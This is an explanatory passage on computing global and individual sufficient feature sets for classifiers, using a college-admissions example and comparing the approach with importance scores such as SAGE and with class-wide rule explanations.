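With a linear model, it is easy to check whether a set of features is sufficient for one person's prediction, because we only have to add up the contributions of the fixed features and give the others their least favorable values. Checking the set for everyone is harder, since we have to know whether anybody's total from the fixed features is close enough to the threshold for the free features to change the prediction.

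To be admitted, an applicant must score at least 8.68 points of log-odds above the classifier's lowest score. An exam pass adds 1.33, so it can change a decision only if some combination of the other features adds at least 7.35 but less than 8.68. Work experience and first-time status together add 7.61, so an applicant with only those two needs the exam pass to be admitted. If a pass added only 0.5, the range would start at 8.18, no combination would fall inside it, and the college could drop the exam without changing any decision.

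With many features, this becomes the *subset sum* problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. Bassan and colleagues use this NP-complete problem to prove that global sets are hard to check for linear models. The difficulty depends on weights with many digits. For a scorecard that gives small whole numbers of points, a program can list all the possible totals.

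For a network, finding the set takes at most one verifier query per feature. Each query checks whether two inputs that differ only in that feature can get different outputs, so the verifier has to analyze two copies of the network. The queries are independent, so they can run in parallel. Many may be unnecessary, because a single example where changing only one feature changes the output proves that the feature belongs to the set. An analyst can look for such examples by changing one feature at a time in real data, then use the verifier only for features where no example was found.

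For trees and networks, proving that a feature is irrelevant to one person's decision is also harder than proving that it is irrelevant to everyone's.

### Methods for real data

With a threshold below 1, each check requires computing $v(S)$. For a decision tree with independent features, Bassan and colleagues compute it from pairs of leaves. This makes a minimal global δ-sufficient set easy to find, unlike one for a single individual.

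For linear models and neural networks, the exact value is #P-hard to compute over all possible inputs. *Unifying Formal Explanations* avoids this by computing the value over a dataset instead. This requires only the model's decision for each row and a comparison of every pair of rows, which is feasible for any model that runs quickly, including large networks.

The shortcut counts rows as agreeing on $S$ only if their values match exactly. This is a serious weakness, because any column with a different value in every row, such as applicant numbers or precise incomes recorded to the cent, gets a value of 1 by itself. Analysts would first have to remove such columns or group their values into ranges, and with grouping the result would depend on the ranges.

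The global and individual versions may differ in difficulty partly because they treat free features differently. Bassan and colleagues prove that the individual version is hard even for a dataset with a single row. That result seems to rely on filling in the individual's free features with values from that row, which creates new inputs for the model. The global calculation only compares complete rows with each other.

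Finding the smallest set is harder than finding an irreducible one. For independent features, Bassan and colleagues use supermodularity to limit how much larger a greedy search's set can be than the smallest one. They describe the limit as constant for a fixed dataset, because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of rows. But features in a dataset are exactly independent only if every combination of their values occurs, which takes at least $2^n$ rows for $n$ features. The logarithm then grows at least in proportion to $n$, and returning all $n$ features would also satisfy a limit of that kind.

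There is little evidence yet of how these methods perform in practice. Yang's (2026) two-page research plan, *On the Computational Tractability of Probabilistic Global and Local Sufficient Explanation*, calls earlier work on the probabilistic version "purely theoretical". By September 2025, Yang had identified models for which the calculation is feasible, including decision trees and forests combined with suitable models of the data. Yang plans tests on large real-world datasets for 2026 and 2027. Yang also notes that ordinary random sampling works badly for rare events, which matters here because an exact global set has to rule out even rare exceptions.

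### Comparison with importance scores

A global importance score shows how much a feature matters on average, but not whether the college can do without it. The exact global set guarantees that no feature outside it affects any applicant's decision, but it doesn't show how much each feature matters. It treats all four admissions features alike, although W and G change twice as many decisions as F and E.

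If every profile is possible and we count the classifier's own decisions as correct, a feature's exact permutation importance is positive when the feature belongs to the global set and zero otherwise. In practice, analysts estimate the score from a sample, which may not include the rare people for whom the feature is decisive. They also usually measure errors against real outcomes, so shuffling a column can correct as many errors as it causes, and a feature that changes many decisions can score zero.

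The connection to SAGE is even closer with a threshold. If SAGE uses squared error and the classifier's own decisions, $v(S) - v(\varnothing)$ is exactly twice the reduction in error that SAGE attributes to knowing $S$. Knowing all four features together raises $v$ by 0.469 and reduces the error by 0.234. SAGE divides that reduction among the features, while a δ-sufficient set contains enough features to reach a given level.

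The features with the highest scores don't always make the best set. Suppose the form records work experience twice, in columns W and W′ that always match. SAGE now gives G a score of 0.091, each copy of W 0.037, and F and E 0.035 each. The three highest-scoring features are G, W and W′, but W′ adds no information to W, so the set's value is still only 0.8125. Replacing W′ with the lower-scoring F raises it to 0.875. A college that chose three columns by their scores would therefore miss a threshold of δ = 0.85, even though G, W and F meet it.

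### Rules for a whole class

The term "global sufficient reason" has a second meaning. Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro use it in *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity* for a condition that guarantees a particular class to anyone who meets it. "Work experience and good grades" is such a condition for admission. It specifies values as well as features, and it doesn't determine the outcome for applicants who don't meet it. A global sufficient set in the sense of Bassan and colleagues contains only features and must determine the decision for every applicant, admitted or rejected. The features {W, G} therefore give a correct rule for admission, but they aren't a global sufficient set unless the college accepts a threshold of 0.8125 or less.

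Calautti and colleagues also allow conditions that compare features with each other. In their loan example, a bank approves anyone with stable employment whose answers about existing debt and good credit history match, meaning they have both or neither. For the college, one such rule would be "a first-time applicant who passed the exam and has either work experience or good grades, but not both". This rule is correct, but most readers would probably find it odd, since having both would do no harm.

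A class can have many rules of this kind, so Calautti and colleagues look for the most general ones. A rule is maximal in one sense if no other correct rule covers all the same profiles and more. The odd rule is maximal in this sense because their language has no "or" that could extend it to applicants who have both. A rule is maximal in a second sense if no correct rule covers more profiles. For the college, only "work experience and good grades" is maximal in the second sense, covering four of the six profiles that lead to admission.

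The two meanings also differ in which models are easy to explain. A class-wide rule is easy to check for linear models but hard to check for decision diagrams, which resemble trees with merged branches. The reverse is true of a global sufficient set. Class-wide rules are hard to check on decision diagrams because they can compare features. A rule that requires several features to be equal can make a simple diagram represent a complicated logical formula. Readers looking up how hard it is to compute a "global sufficient reason" therefore need to check which definition the paper uses.

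Some practical methods learn class-wide rules from the reasons for individual decisions. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) does this for a linear model that classifies documents by their own words and those of linked documents. The method computes one sufficient reason per document with the deletion algorithm, records which words it contains and how many links away they are, and trains decision trees on these records to predict the model's output. The paths through the trees become the rules. On the datasets tested, these rules matched the model's decisions up to 30.2% better than those from an earlier method, and the method produced up to 83.8% fewer rules.

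The individual reasons are exact, but the rules come from a decision tree, which can generalize wrongly. Cavalcante and Rocha judge the rules by how often they agree with the model. The rules also refer to words in a document's sufficient reason, not just words in the document. Before applying a rule to a new document, one has to compute a sufficient reason for that document, and a different deletion order might produce a different reason and therefore a different result.
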